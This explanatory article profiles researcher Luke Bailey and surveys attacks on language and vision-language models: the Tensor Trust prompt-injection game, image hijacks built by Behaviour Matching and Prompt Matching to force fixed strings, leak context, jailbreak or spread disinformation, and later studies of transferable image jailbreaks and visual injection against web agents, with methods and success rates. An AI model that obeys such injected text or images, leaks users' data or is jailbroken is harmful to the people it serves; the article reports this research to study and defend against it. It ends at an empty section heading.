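# Luke Bailey: From Research at CHAI to a PhD at Stanford

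## Education, supervisors and co-authors

Luke Bailey is a PhD student in computer science at Stanford University. They study the robustness of AI models, meaning how well a model behaves as intended when someone designs inputs to make it fail. Before Stanford, Bailey studied at Harvard and worked with researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research institute at the University of California, Berkeley. That work led to two papers. One drew on Tensor Trust, an online game whose players attacked and defended language models. The other introduced image hijacks, which are images that control a model's behavior when given to it as input.

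Both papers appeared at major machine-learning conferences in 2024, and the timing probably explains much of the attention they drew. Companies were connecting language models to email, web pages and files, so a model's input increasingly contained material from strangers. Ong, who shares first authorship of the image hijacks paper with Bailey, writes on a personal homepage that the images forced models to output text of the attacker's choosing, leak what was in their context window (the text a model is processing) and comply with harmful instructions.

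Nearly all of Bailey's research is joint. ML Anthology's page *Bailey, Luke* has twelve entries, which represent six papers once duplicates and workshop versions are merged. Each of the six has at least four authors, and one has sixteen. Bailey is listed first on three.

### What an attack on a model is

A language model takes in text and produces text. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes in images, so a user can show it a photograph or screenshot and ask about it. The model converts both words and images into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and computes its answer by doing arithmetic on them. Someone who knows the numbers inside the model can therefore calculate how each small change to the input would change the output.

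An adversarial example exploits this. It is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that the model responds wrongly. For an image, the attacker starts with an ordinary picture $x$, chooses the output $y$ they would like to see, and searches for a change $\delta$ to the pixels that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

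Here $f$ is the model and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its output is from $y$. The search repeatedly computes which direction of change for each pixel would bring the output closer to $y$, then moves every pixel a little that way. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8, which a person would struggle to notice. In an attack on an image classifier, $y$ is a wrong label, but in an attack on a VLM it can be a whole sentence, which makes the attack much more useful to an attacker.

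Two other terms describe an attacker's aim. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training teaches it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The attacker is usually the user. In a prompt injection, an outside party plants text that makes the model disregard the instructions of whoever deployed it. For example, an email might contain an instruction for an assistant that reads its owner's mail to forward the last ten emails to a stranger. The injection works if the assistant obeys. Attackers can pursue either aim with text or images.

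How hard an attack is depends on the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can use the model's internal parameters to run the pixel search above directly. Anyone has this access if the developer publishes the parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as is normal with a commercial chatbot. An attacker can try to get around this limit by building the attack on an open model and hoping it transfers, meaning it also works on the closed one. Bailey took part in a large 2024 study of whether image attacks transfer.

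### Harvard

Bailey took a joint degree in computer science and mathematics at Harvard. The Future of Life Institute's profile page, *Luke Bailey*, lists a B.A. in both subjects and an M.S. in computer science.

The earliest paper, *SpeedLimit* (Chai, Bailey and colleagues, September 2022), presents an automatic search for versions of the language model BERT that answer within a fixed time limit. Storing the parameters as 8-bit integers during the search led to models that were up to 2.7% more accurate on one benchmark than the previous best method's and, on average, less than a third of the size. Yuji Chai and Bailey contributed equally, and a version of the paper appeared at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2023.

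Bailey also did undergraduate research in Harvard's Data to Actionable Knowledge lab, where Weiwei Pan, Yaniv Yacoby and Siddharth Swaroop advised them. Pan and Swaroop were among the co-authors on the second workshop paper of 2023, the first sign of Bailey's interest in how models can go wrong.

That paper is about soft prompts. An ordinary prompt is text, and the model converts each piece of it into a vector. In prompt tuning, an algorithm instead adjusts the vectors directly until the model does some task well, without changing the model itself. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a prompt in the model's hidden space that need not correspond to any meaningful text. In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that the learned vectors lie in regions separate from those that hold natural language,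 so reading them as if they were words, as researchers had tried to do, may mislead. They also warned that a prompt nobody can read is a possible security hole, because someone could use it to manipulate a deployed model.

A later project page, *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, gives an example of how hard soft prompts can be to interpret. For a soft prompt trained to make a model's answers concise, the nearest real words included "London", a Bengali word for "of individuals" and a Chinese character for "to intimidate". Each had a cosine similarity to the learned vector of about 0.09, where 1 would mean that the two point in the same direction. The project page cites Bailey's paper for the view that soft prompts are uninterpretable, and disputes that view. At Harvard, Patel, Wang and colleagues tried to train readable prompts from the start in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*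 (2025). In their experiments with GPT-2, a small and old model, more readable prompts performed worse on the task. Another follow-up, *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025), cites Bailey's paper for the idea that soft prompts exploit a model, and uses them to test what a model can be pushed into doing.

This small paper is technically related to the image attacks. A typical VLM turns a picture into vectors that sit alongside the vectors for the user's words, and, as with a soft prompt, nothing forces the picture's vectors to resemble those of any sentence. Only someone who can insert vectors into the model can use a soft prompt, but anyone able to send the model a picture can use an image.

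### CHAI and Stuart Russell

The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers on AI alignment, describes the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) as an institute "founded and led by Stuart Russell" that focuses on provably beneficial behaviour. It aims to design AI systems that can be shown, ideally by mathematical argument, to act in people's interests. Russell is a professor of computer science at Berkeley and wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. More than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use the textbook, according to CHAI's staff page, *Our People*. Mark Nitzberg is the institute's executive director.

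Some of CHAI's best-known work is theoretical. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a PhD student there, and his advisers, including Russell, analysed an "off-switch game" in which a human wants to turn off a robot that can disable its own switch. They showed that the robot is more likely to let the human turn it off if it is unsure how valuable the various outcomes are. Bailey's projects with CHAI instead measured how easily people could subvert existing models.

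Russell co-authored both the Tensor Trust and the image hijacks papers, but Bailey's adviser for that work was Scott Emmons, according to Bailey's homepage. An older copy of Emmons's homepage describes Emmons as a PhD student at Berkeley who worked with CHAI and had Russell as adviser.

### The recurring co-authors

Emmons is Bailey's most frequent collaborator. They worked together on image hijacks, the transfer study, and a later study of defences that monitor a model's internal activity. Emmons has since finished the PhD and worked as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. MATS's profile, *Scott Emmons*, describes that job in the past tense; CHAI's staff page still lists it as current, but looks out of date. At MATS, a programme that pairs newer researchers with mentors in AI safety, Emmons supervises projects on how outside parties can evaluate AI systems. Emmons also co-founded FAR.AI,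 a research nonprofit.

Euan Ong, one of the two people who led the image hijacks work, was an undergraduate at Cambridge and an intern at CHAI. Ong now works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and previously worked there on robustness. Ong later helped a large team build "constitutional classifiers", a defence against jailbreaks. Expert attackers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that opens up forbidden topics in general.

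Sam Toyer is first author of the Tensor Trust paper. Toyer did a PhD under Russell from 2018 to 2024 and then joined OpenAI's model safety team, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's alumni page *Sam Toyer*. Olivia Watkins, the second author, also went from a Berkeley PhD to OpenAI.

Rylan Schaeffer is first author on the transfer study, and Bailey is third of sixteen. Schaeffer is a computer science PhD student in the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research group, whose head, Sanmi Koyejo, is also a co-author. Emmons is a co-author too, so the project linked Bailey's Berkeley connections to Stanford, Bailey's new university.

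Stephen Casper and Erik Jenner, who co-authored the study on monitoring a model's internal activity, both held the same fellowship as Bailey. Casper held it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the class of 2022. Jenner is one of Russell's PhD students. Bailey's link with CHAI continued after he left.

### Stanford

At Stanford, Bailey has two advisers, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Tengyu Ma. Hashimoto, an assistant professor, describes using robustness and worst-case performance to study machine learning problems in a profile for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. This clearly fits Bailey's earlier work, because an average score can hide a rare input that breaks a model, and an attacker looks for that input. Ma's influence is clearer in the recent papers, since Ma and Kefan Dong had already trained models to prove theorems by having one model set problems for another.

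Bailey most likely began the PhD in autumn 2024. Their homepage still describes a "first year" student who already holds a Vitalik Buterin Fellowship, and the Future of Life Institute, which awards it, lists Bailey in the class of 2024. If so, Bailey is now in the third year, and the homepage is about two years old. The best recent evidence of their position is an April 2026 paper, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which lists a Stanford affiliation for all five authors, including both advisers.

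A Stanford Graduate Fellowship and the Future of Life Institute's Buterin Fellowship fund Bailey's PhD. The Buterin Fellowship, named after a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, supports research on "AI existential safety", which the institute defines as work on how AI could cause a catastrophe that permanently curtails humanity's potential, and on how to make one less likely. According to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page, the fellowship covers tuition and fees for five years, living costs of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and $10,000 of research expenses.

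The current terms also require fellows to agree to give half of their gross pay, including stock options, to charity if, within two years of finishing, they join a company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence without pushing for strong binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies. If the class of 2024 accepted the same condition, it would apply to the employers that Toyer and Ong chose. The institute took no new applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme.

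## Two studies of attacks with CHAI: Tensor Trust and image hijacks

Bailey's two papers with CHAI both study how a model that reads material from strangers may end up following their instructions. People wrote the Tensor Trust attacks by hand, while an algorithm computed the image hijacks. Both projects date from 2023, and the models they tested are several generations old.

### Tensor Trust

The game simulates a bank in which each player guards an account of play money with three pieces of text: an opening defence, a secret access code and a closing defence. The opening and closing defences tell a language model to reply "access granted" only to someone who enters the code. To break in, another player writes a text without seeing the defences or the code. The game places this text between the two defences and passes the combined text to the model. If the model grants access, the attacker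 takes a share of the defender's money; otherwise, the defender earns a small reward.

If the game had no access code, a player could tell the model to refuse everybody, which would be secure but useless. The game therefore accepts a defence only if the model grants access when given the correct code, much as a real application has to keep serving its users. Attackers can hijack the model by overriding the defence so that the model grants access without the code, or they can extract the code by getting the model to reveal its instructions, and then type it in.

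When the team launched the game, they argued that developers were fixing failures one at a time, as users found them and posted them online. Developers who work this way can fix failures only as fast as users find them. The team wanted a large collection of attacks so that researchers could look for the causes of the failures. The game also made attacks easy to score, because a program can check whether a model replied with two particular words, whereas judging whether an email assistant broke a complicated instruction can require a person.

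Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) released 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences in *Tensor Trust*. When they presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024), they had 563,349 attacks, 294,680 of them distinct, and 118,377 defences. The team built the benchmarks from only the first 127,000 attacks, all aimed at GPT-3.5 Turbo. Bailey, fifth of the twelve authors, worked on the game and the write-up and came up with the idea for what the benchmarks should test.

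To see how players were winning, the team sorted 3,912 successful attacks by topic. Many players asked or ordered the model to give in. Others drew it into a role-play, or padded their text with long runs of repeated characters, which made the model stop following the defence above it. Players could see the attacks made on their own accounts and reuse the ones that worked, so effective attacks spread through the game within weeks.

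The hijacking benchmark has 775 pairs of an attack and a defence, and the extraction benchmark has 569. Both measure robustness, the share of attacks that fail, and defence validity, the share of correct codes that the model accepts. GPT-4 did best, resisting 84.3% of hijacks and 69.1% of extractions while still accepting most correct codes. GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted only 18.4% and 12.3%, but the comparison is biased against it because the team kept only attacks that fooled at least two of three reference models, one of which was GPT-3.5 Turbo.

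The smallest Llama 2 model shows why the second score matters. It resisted 66.1% of hijacks, more than Claude 2 did, but it refused nearly everyone, accepting only 19.1% of correct codes. The same shortcut still worked in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), where a model that refused almost every unsafe-looking request scored about 91% for robustness on Tensor Trust.

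The team also adapted three of the players' attacks to request a joke that the commercial chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard normally declined to tell. One attack worked reliably on all three, while the other two did no better than irrelevant text. Getting seriously harmful content from such products took further manual work. The game therefore revealed some weaknesses that existed outside it, but an attacker could not count on an entry copied from the dataset to work.

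GPT-3.5 Turbo already distinguished "system" messages, meant for the developer's instructions, from "user" messages, but the Tensor Trust team found that the choice of label for each part of the text made little difference to the attacks. OpenAI has since trained models to rank instructions by who sent them. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Toyer, used this kind of training to raise GPT-5-Mini's Tensor Trust score from 86% to 94% when the defence was in the system message. They also checked for needless refusals with a version in which the model was free to comply, and the score there went from 91% to 90%.

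Prompt injection is now much harder but still possible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that an attacker with 15 attempts had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against that model on an external benchmark, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor.

### Image hijacks: the threat and the method

Tensor Trust players had to think up each attack themselves. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) automated this process and used images instead of text.

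"Image Hijacks" considers a personal assistant built on a vision-language model that can read its owner's email, browse the web, send messages and make purchases. The model only produces text, and a separate program carries out any commands in it, so anyone who controls the text controls the actions. Suppose an attacker places an altered picture on a web page, and the owner asks the assistant about the page. The picture looks ordinary to the owner, but it could make the assistant write a command that emails the owner's private data to the attacker.

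The attacker cannot know what the owner will ask, so the picture has to work whatever the question. This is what the team's algorithm, Behaviour Matching, is for. The attacker writes down a target behaviour $B$, which gives the output they want for each possible user input $c$. The algorithm then searches for the image that brings the model closest to that behaviour over a large set $C$ of inputs:

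$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x \in \text{Image}} \; \sum_{c \in C} \mathcal{L}\big(M(x, c),\, B(c)\big)$$

Here $M(x,c)$ is the model's output when it receives image $x$ and text $c$. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model gives high probability to each token of the target, given the target tokens before it. The search over pixels works as it does for any adversarial image, except that it sums the loss over the many user inputs in $C$. If $C$ is large and varied enough, the image should also work on questions outside $C$.

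Bailey and colleagues used this method for three attacks. The fixed-string attack makes the model reply to everything with the same sentence, such as one with a link to a malicious site. The leak-context attack makes it write a command that emails the user's own text to the attacker. This is harder because the model must reproduce a template exactly while filling it with different text each time. The jailbreak attack aims only to make the model begin its reply to each harmful request by agreeing, on the theory that it will then often carry on.

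The fourth attack, disinformation, needed something more. The team wanted the model to behave as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. Writing out thousands of questions with suitably altered answers would be laborious, but it is easy to express the idea as an instruction. Their solution, Prompt Matching, is to put the instruction $p$ in front of each user input, show the model an ordinary image $I$, and record what it does. That record becomes the target:

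$$B_p(c) = M(I,\; p + c)$$

The method then searches for an image that produces the same outputs when the instruction is absent.

A more direct approach would be to make the picture's vectors resemble the instruction's vectors. Another group had tried this and failed, as did Bailey and colleagues in informal tests. The model's vectors for pictures lie too far from its vectors for words. Prompt Matching avoids this problem because it compares the model's outputs rather than the vectors.

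Prompt Matching also relies on the model's full output probabilities, not just the text it would write. Most questions, such as what the capital of the United States is, have nothing to do with the Eiffel Tower, and the model answers them the same way with or without the instruction. A search that compared only the text would get no information from these questions. But the instruction slightly changes the probabilities of words that don't appear in the answer, which gives the search something to match on every input. Researchers who train small models to imitate large ones use full probabilities for the same reason.

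### How well the hijacks worked

The team tested the attacks on LLaVA, an open VLM that combines an image encoder with LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a language model with safety training. They scored each image on user inputs not used in the search: 1,000 ordinary instructions for the fixed string, 100 harmful requests for the jailbreak and 20 questions about the Eiffel Tower for disinformation. For comparison, they ran the leading automatic text attack of the time, which appends a string of nonsense to the user's message. The table gives the success rates they reported, grouped by the maximum change allowed to any pixel.

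| Limit on the image | Fixed string | Leak context | Jailbreak | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Unaltered image | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Text attack | 13.5% | 0% | 82% | not run |

According to the paper's abstract, every attack type succeeded more than 80% of the time, and the attacks needed only small changes to the image. Both claims hold at once for three of the four attacks. The fixed-string, leak and jailbreak attacks each succeeded at least 90% of the time when a pixel could change by up to 16/255, or about 6% of its range. With a limit of 8/255, the leak attack's success rate fell to 73%.

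Disinformation is the exception. It reached 85% only when the search could change the picture without limit. At 64/255, a large change covering a quarter of the range, it reached 70%, and at 16/255 it worked on two of the 20 questions, or 10%. With the unlimited images, the model also applied the false claim to questions that the instruction had not mentioned. When asked which river runs beside the tower, it named the Tiber.

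A looser limit sometimes gave a worse result. It allows every image that a tighter one does, so the best possible image cannot get worse, but the search can do a worse job of finding it. For the jailbreak, Bailey and colleagues suggest that the search, given more freedom, focused too narrowly on the agreeable opening. It found images that made the model produce that opening and then stop without giving any harmful information, which the researchers counted as failures.

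Text attacks did better than the paper's summary suggests. Bailey and colleagues concluded that images are the stronger route, which is clearly right for leaking context, where the text attack never succeeded. But on jailbreaks the text attack reached 82%, compared with 92% for the best images, and it beat the images with no limit. Its 13.5% success rate on the fixed string reflects the team's requirement of an exact match, which they imposed because a garbled link would be useless or would make the user suspicious. Most of the text attack's outputs did contain the whole target sentence, followed by a few stray tokens, so a victim might well have clicked the link anyway.

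The team also tested a more realistic case, in which the attacker controls only part of what the assistant sees, such as one picture in a screenshot of a web page. A patch in a fixed place covering 7% of the image made the assistant output the fixed string 95% of the time, but leaked the user's text only 4% of the time. A patch that could appear anywhere had to cover about half the image to force the fixed string reliably, and at that size it never leaked anything. In 2023, stealing data through one picture on a screen was therefore much harder than you would expect from the headline figures.

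Most hijacks resemble noise, but the moving patches contained recognisable shapes, including words from the target sentence, a downward arrow and something like the Windows logo. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a patch that has to work anywhere cannot exploit quirks tied to one position, so the search finds features that have the same effect on the model wherever they appear.

Several other groups were attacking VLMs with images in the same months, and some had already forced a model to repeat a chosen sentence or produce toxic text. Bailey and colleagues added a single method that covered many behaviours and systematic tests under different limits. In a companion post on the Alignment Forum, also called *Image Hijacks*, they suggested that safety auditors could check whether a model has a dangerous capability by trying to build an image that brings it out.

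### Defences

Bailey and colleagues tested two simple defences against the fixed-string images and called the results preliminary. One added random noise to each incoming image to try to disrupt the tuned pattern, and the other compressed the image as a JPEG, which discards fine detail. Moving patches still worked under high levels of both, probably because noise and compression leave large shapes intact. Images made with a larger pixel budget, which allows more visible changes, withstood noise better than those made with a smaller one.

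That may not be very reassuring, because the team had not designed any of these images to survive a defence. An attacker who expects compression can search for an image that still works after it. Many defences for image classifiers had failed when researchers designed new attacks against them in this way. Bailey and colleagues point to certified defences as the alternative, which come with a mathematical guarantee that no change within a given limit will alter the model's output.

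Bailey and colleagues doubted that a fix would come soon, citing slow progress on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Researchers had written hundreds of papers on defending classifiers against adversarial images, yet between October 2020 and August 2023 the best accuracy under attack, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, rose only from 65.88% to 70.69%. They wrote that if VLMs are as hard to defend, the problem could stay unsolved for years.

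The argument depends on that condition. The CIFAR-10 figures are for a defender facing an attacker with white-box access, which the image hijacks also needed. Bailey and colleagues expected many products to rely on open models, which do face such attackers. A company that keeps its parameters private is safer, at least if hijacks do not transfer between models. The fixed-string images built for LLaVA never succeeded on a second VLM.

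## Whether image attacks work on models they were not built for

The threat image hijacks pose to closed commercial models depends on whether images built on an open VLM also work on closed ones. If they do, keeping parameters private offers little protection, because an attacker can prepare the images on a free model before querying the target. If they don't, image hijacks mainly threaten products that run on open models.

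In 2023, researchers had good reasons to expect image attacks to transfer between models. Images that fool one image classifier often fool another. Zou and colleagues had also just used open language models to find strings of nonsense text that jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

### One image for two models

Bailey and colleagues tested transfer in the image hijacks paper. The second VLM on which their LLaVA images had failed was BLIP-2, and images built for BLIP-2 failed on LLaVA too. They then borrowed an idea from the text attacks and searched for one image that would work on two models at once, by adding the models' losses together:

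$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \sum_{c \in C} \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_1(x,c),\, B(c)\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(M_2(x,c),\, B(c)\big)\Big]$$

The researchers searched for a single image that would work on both LLaVA and InstructBLIP, hoping it would rely less on the quirks of either model. The image succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but 0% on BLIP-2, which the search had not used.

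BLIP-2's loss fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If that figure is an average per token (a word or part of a word), as is usual, the typical probability of each token in the target sentence rose from under 1% to between about 2% and 5%. That is still far too low to produce the whole sentence, but Bailey and colleagues suggested that an attack on a larger ensemble (a group of models attacked together) might transfer. The evidence for this was thin, because they had tried several settings and reported the run with the lowest loss on BLIP-2.

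### The 2024 study

Bailey co-authored *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024), which tried building attacks against ensembles of eight vision-language models (VLMs). The team used more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 that they trained themselves. Most belonged to Prismatic, a family of VLMs that combine different image encoders, language models and training data, so the team could check which similarities between two models help an attack transfer from one to the other.

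They built images to jailbreak models rather than to make them output a fixed string. Claude 3 Opus graded whether the answers were both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions, so an image that only made a model produce nonsense did not count as a success.

Every image optimised against a single model worked on that model, usually within 500 steps, but failed on all others. This was true even when the models shared an image encoder or a language model, and regardless of whether they had safety training. Each image optimised against an ensemble of eight models jailbroke all eight but failed on every model outside the ensemble.

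Oddly, attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images give the search too much freedom. A 20-token text attack has roughly $10^{100}$ possible values, while an image of the size they used has about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$, so the search can find an image that works on those eight models without exploiting anything that models have in common. If they are right, adding more models won't help much, and an attacker would do better to restrict what the image can look like.

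The team then looked for easier cases, and found some:

- They took four VLMs with identical starting parameters, three of which had seen extra training data. An image for the fourth raised the harmfulness score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model.
- They attacked a VLM after one pass through its training data, then tried the image on later versions of the same model. After three passes the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% or so that the model scored with no attack.
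- They attacked eight "highly similar" models together and tried the image on a ninth. This brought the score close to its maximum, except on one model.

A VLM has a small network, the connector, that converts the image encoder's output into vectors for the language model. The developers of the resistant VLM had trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model. The starting point was otherwise the same, so how images enter the language model seems to matter a great deal.

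An attacker will rarely have eight near-copies of a closed commercial model, so these exceptions did not make the threat much worse. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to find transferable attacks despite serious effort, but stressed that they were not claiming such attacks cannot exist. They had not tried more sophisticated searches, and wrote that optimising the images differently might have changed the result.

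Schaeffer and colleagues also had to explain why Niu and colleagues had reported successful transfer earlier that year. Niu's team counted an attack as successful if the answer did not open with a stock refusal, and did not report how often the models complied without an attack. When Schaeffer's team gave one of Niu's example prompts to the same model without an image, it wrote an almost identical harmful answer. A success rate for transfer is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know how often the model complies without an attack.

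### Shared data and private representations

The failure needed explaining because attacks on classifiers and text attacks commonly transfer between models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (October 2025), and thanked Bailey for early discussions. They distinguish attacks on the data a model receives from attacks on its representation, the list of numbers it computes from the data. Two models with similar training will treat the same data in similar ways, so a change to the data affects both. But the models can store the same information in different numbers, so a change that works on one model's numbers may not work on the other's.

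A two-dimensional example makes this concrete. Suppose network A turns an input $x$ into the representation $\phi_A(x) = (3, 1)$ and computes its output by taking the dot product with fixed weights $w_A = (1, 0)$. The output is 3. Network B does the same with everything rotated clockwise by 90 degrees:

$$\phi_B(x) = (1, -3), \qquad w_B = (0, -1), \qquad w_B \cdot \phi_B(x) = 3.$$

Because B rotates both the representation and the weights, the two networks give the same output for every input. An attacker who can add a vector of length 1 to A's representation, and wants to raise the output as far as possible, will add $\delta = (1, 0)$. Then:

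$$w_A \cdot \big((3,1) + (1,0)\big) = 4, \qquad w_B \cdot \big((1,-3) + (1,0)\big) = 3.$$

The attack harms A as much as its budget allows and does not harm B. The attacker would have had to add $(0, -1)$ to harm B. Now suppose the attacker instead changes the input to some $x'$ for which A's representation is $(4, 1)$. B's representation becomes $(1, -4)$, and both networks output 4.

In general, the share of the harm that carries over is $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle through which the rotation turns the weight vector. The share is 1 when the representations line up and 0 at 90 degrees. Real models use thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. If the rotation is random and the representation has $H$ dimensions, the average absolute value of the share is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. For $H = 4096$, a common value in language models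 of 7 or 8 billion parameters, that is just over 1%. The share is also negative half the time, which means the attack pushes the output the wrong way.

Gupta and colleagues class image attacks as attacks on representations, even though pixels are also data that models share. They argue that text is the real data for a VLM assembled from a language model and an image encoder. An image reaches the language model only as vectors from a connector specific to that VLM, so it acts much like a soft prompt.

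Their experiments mostly support this. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to the pixels carried over from one classifier to another, but changes to the internal layers mostly did not. Soft prompts that jailbroke one language model rarely worked on an unrelated one, but worked on fine-tuned versions of the same model, whose representations were almost parallel. Text attacks built on two Prismatic VLMs reached up to 100% success on some of the others but failed completely on some. The team also skipped the connector and optimised its output vectors against the language model alone. Those attacks transferred, which again suggests that the connector is the obstacle.

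The mathematics covers only networks that differ by a rotation or a similar transformation, and real models differ in more complicated ways. The experiments leave out models that process images and text together from the start, which is how Gupta and colleagues say most of the largest commercial models work. They also note that some researchers think models' representations are becoming more alike as models grow, in which case attacks that fail today could start to transfer.

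### UltraBreak

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (February 2026), Cui, Li and colleagues reported image jailbreaks that were built on a single open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and transfer to others. Their method, UltraBreak, restricts the kinds of image the search can produce and rewards answers with the right meaning instead of exact words. It uses the same image for all harmful requests. The table gives UltraBreak's success rates on five other open VLMs with two sets of requests. The 2024 study also used one of these sets, AdvBench.

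| Target model | SafeBench, no attack | SafeBench, UltraBreak | AdvBench, no attack | AdvBench, UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.9% | 72.7% | 1.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.3% | 60.3% | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 21.4% | 92.9% |
| Kimi-VL | 39.4% | 67.9% | 4.4% | 30.4% |
| GLM-4.1V | 46.0% | 66.0% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| Average | 40.6% | 71.1% | 6.0% | 52.2% |

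The gains on commercial models were smaller. Success rose from 26% to 38.8% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. The average was 20% without the attack and 32.3% with it. All three are small, cheap models, and the team left out the most harmful requests. They also found that transfer generally weakens as the target model gets larger.

Some of UltraBreak's success comes from the extra text it wraps around each request. Cui and colleagues measured the effect of that text alone on four of the open target models. On LLaVA-1.6, the text achieved 91.2% on AdvBench without any image, so the image added almost nothing. On the other three, it achieved between 0.4% and 10.4%, so the image accounted for most of the attack's success there. They did not test the text alone on the commercial models, where the results would have been most useful.

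UltraBreak does not really contradict the 2024 result, because it uses a different search, adds text and attacks newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues had named better constraints on the image as a likely way forward. When Cui and colleagues removed the image constraints from UltraBreak, success on AdvBench fell from 35.8% to 2.3% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 30% to 9.4% on GLM-4.1V, which is much more like the 2024 failures. UltraBreak does undermine the more hopeful reading of the 2024 study, that VLMs are inherently robust to transferred images.

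It may also fit the explanation by Gupta and colleagues. The constrained images contained shapes resembling letters, as did some of Bailey's moving patches. Most VLMs learn to read text in pictures, so such shapes could have a similar meaning across many models, whereas fine-grained noise has meaning only for the model it was tuned on.

### Tests on current models and agents

Later in 2026, Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported higher success rates on stronger commercial models in *Jailbreak Connectivity*. Images they built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 41.9% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An older method that writes the harmful request into the picture succeeded 17.3% and 19.7% of the time, respectively.

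These figures are less alarming than they look, for two reasons. The method relies on small classifiers trained on the target models' responses, so an attacker must first send the target many images and record how it responds. The averages also include requests for financial and legal advice, which were among the categories where the attack succeeded most often on GPT-5.6. Cui and colleagues had dropped those topics from one of their tests because it is debatable whether answering such requests does harm.

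Attacks transfer much better when they only aim to make a model misperceive a picture. Bailey and colleagues noted in the image hijacks paper that other groups' transferable attacks changed what a model saw, while theirs hid instructions. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues used three open image encoders to alter pictures so that models would describe a different scene. With changes of at most 16/255 per pixel, this worked 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. At 8/255, the average across six of those models fell to 47.7%.

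Image attacks that transfer between models can do real damage without any jailbreak. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to flag violent, sexual, shocking and illegal images. GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of the images before they were altered and only 9.1% afterwards, while Claude's rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably prevent this. The result also fits poorly with the theory that pictures act like private representations, since the same kind of pixel changes worked on many unrelated models.

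Some attackers may not need tuned pixels. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) hid harmful requests in picture ciphers and puzzles, which exploit a model's ability to understand images. The picture cipher worked 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent text cipher.

The assistant that Bailey and colleagues imagined in 2023 now exists as agents that read screenshots and click on web pages. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a transfer test on such agents from November. Attack pages tuned against an agent running Qwen3-VL-8B compromised agents running Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 97% to 98% for the original agent. The researchers had selected the pages, so a typical attack would probably do worse.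 The attacks also used whole web pages to lure the agent to the attacker's site, rather than a single picture with altered pixels.

Evidence on single pictures is weaker. *AgentHijack* (2026) describes image patches that make an agent tamper with files or stop services on its user's computer, but in the main experiments each patch targets the same model the researchers used to build it. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) also assumes white-box access. Neither design can show whether a picture tuned on an open model would make a closed commercial agent carry out the attacker's chosen command.

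## Research at Stanford: robustness, policy and self-play

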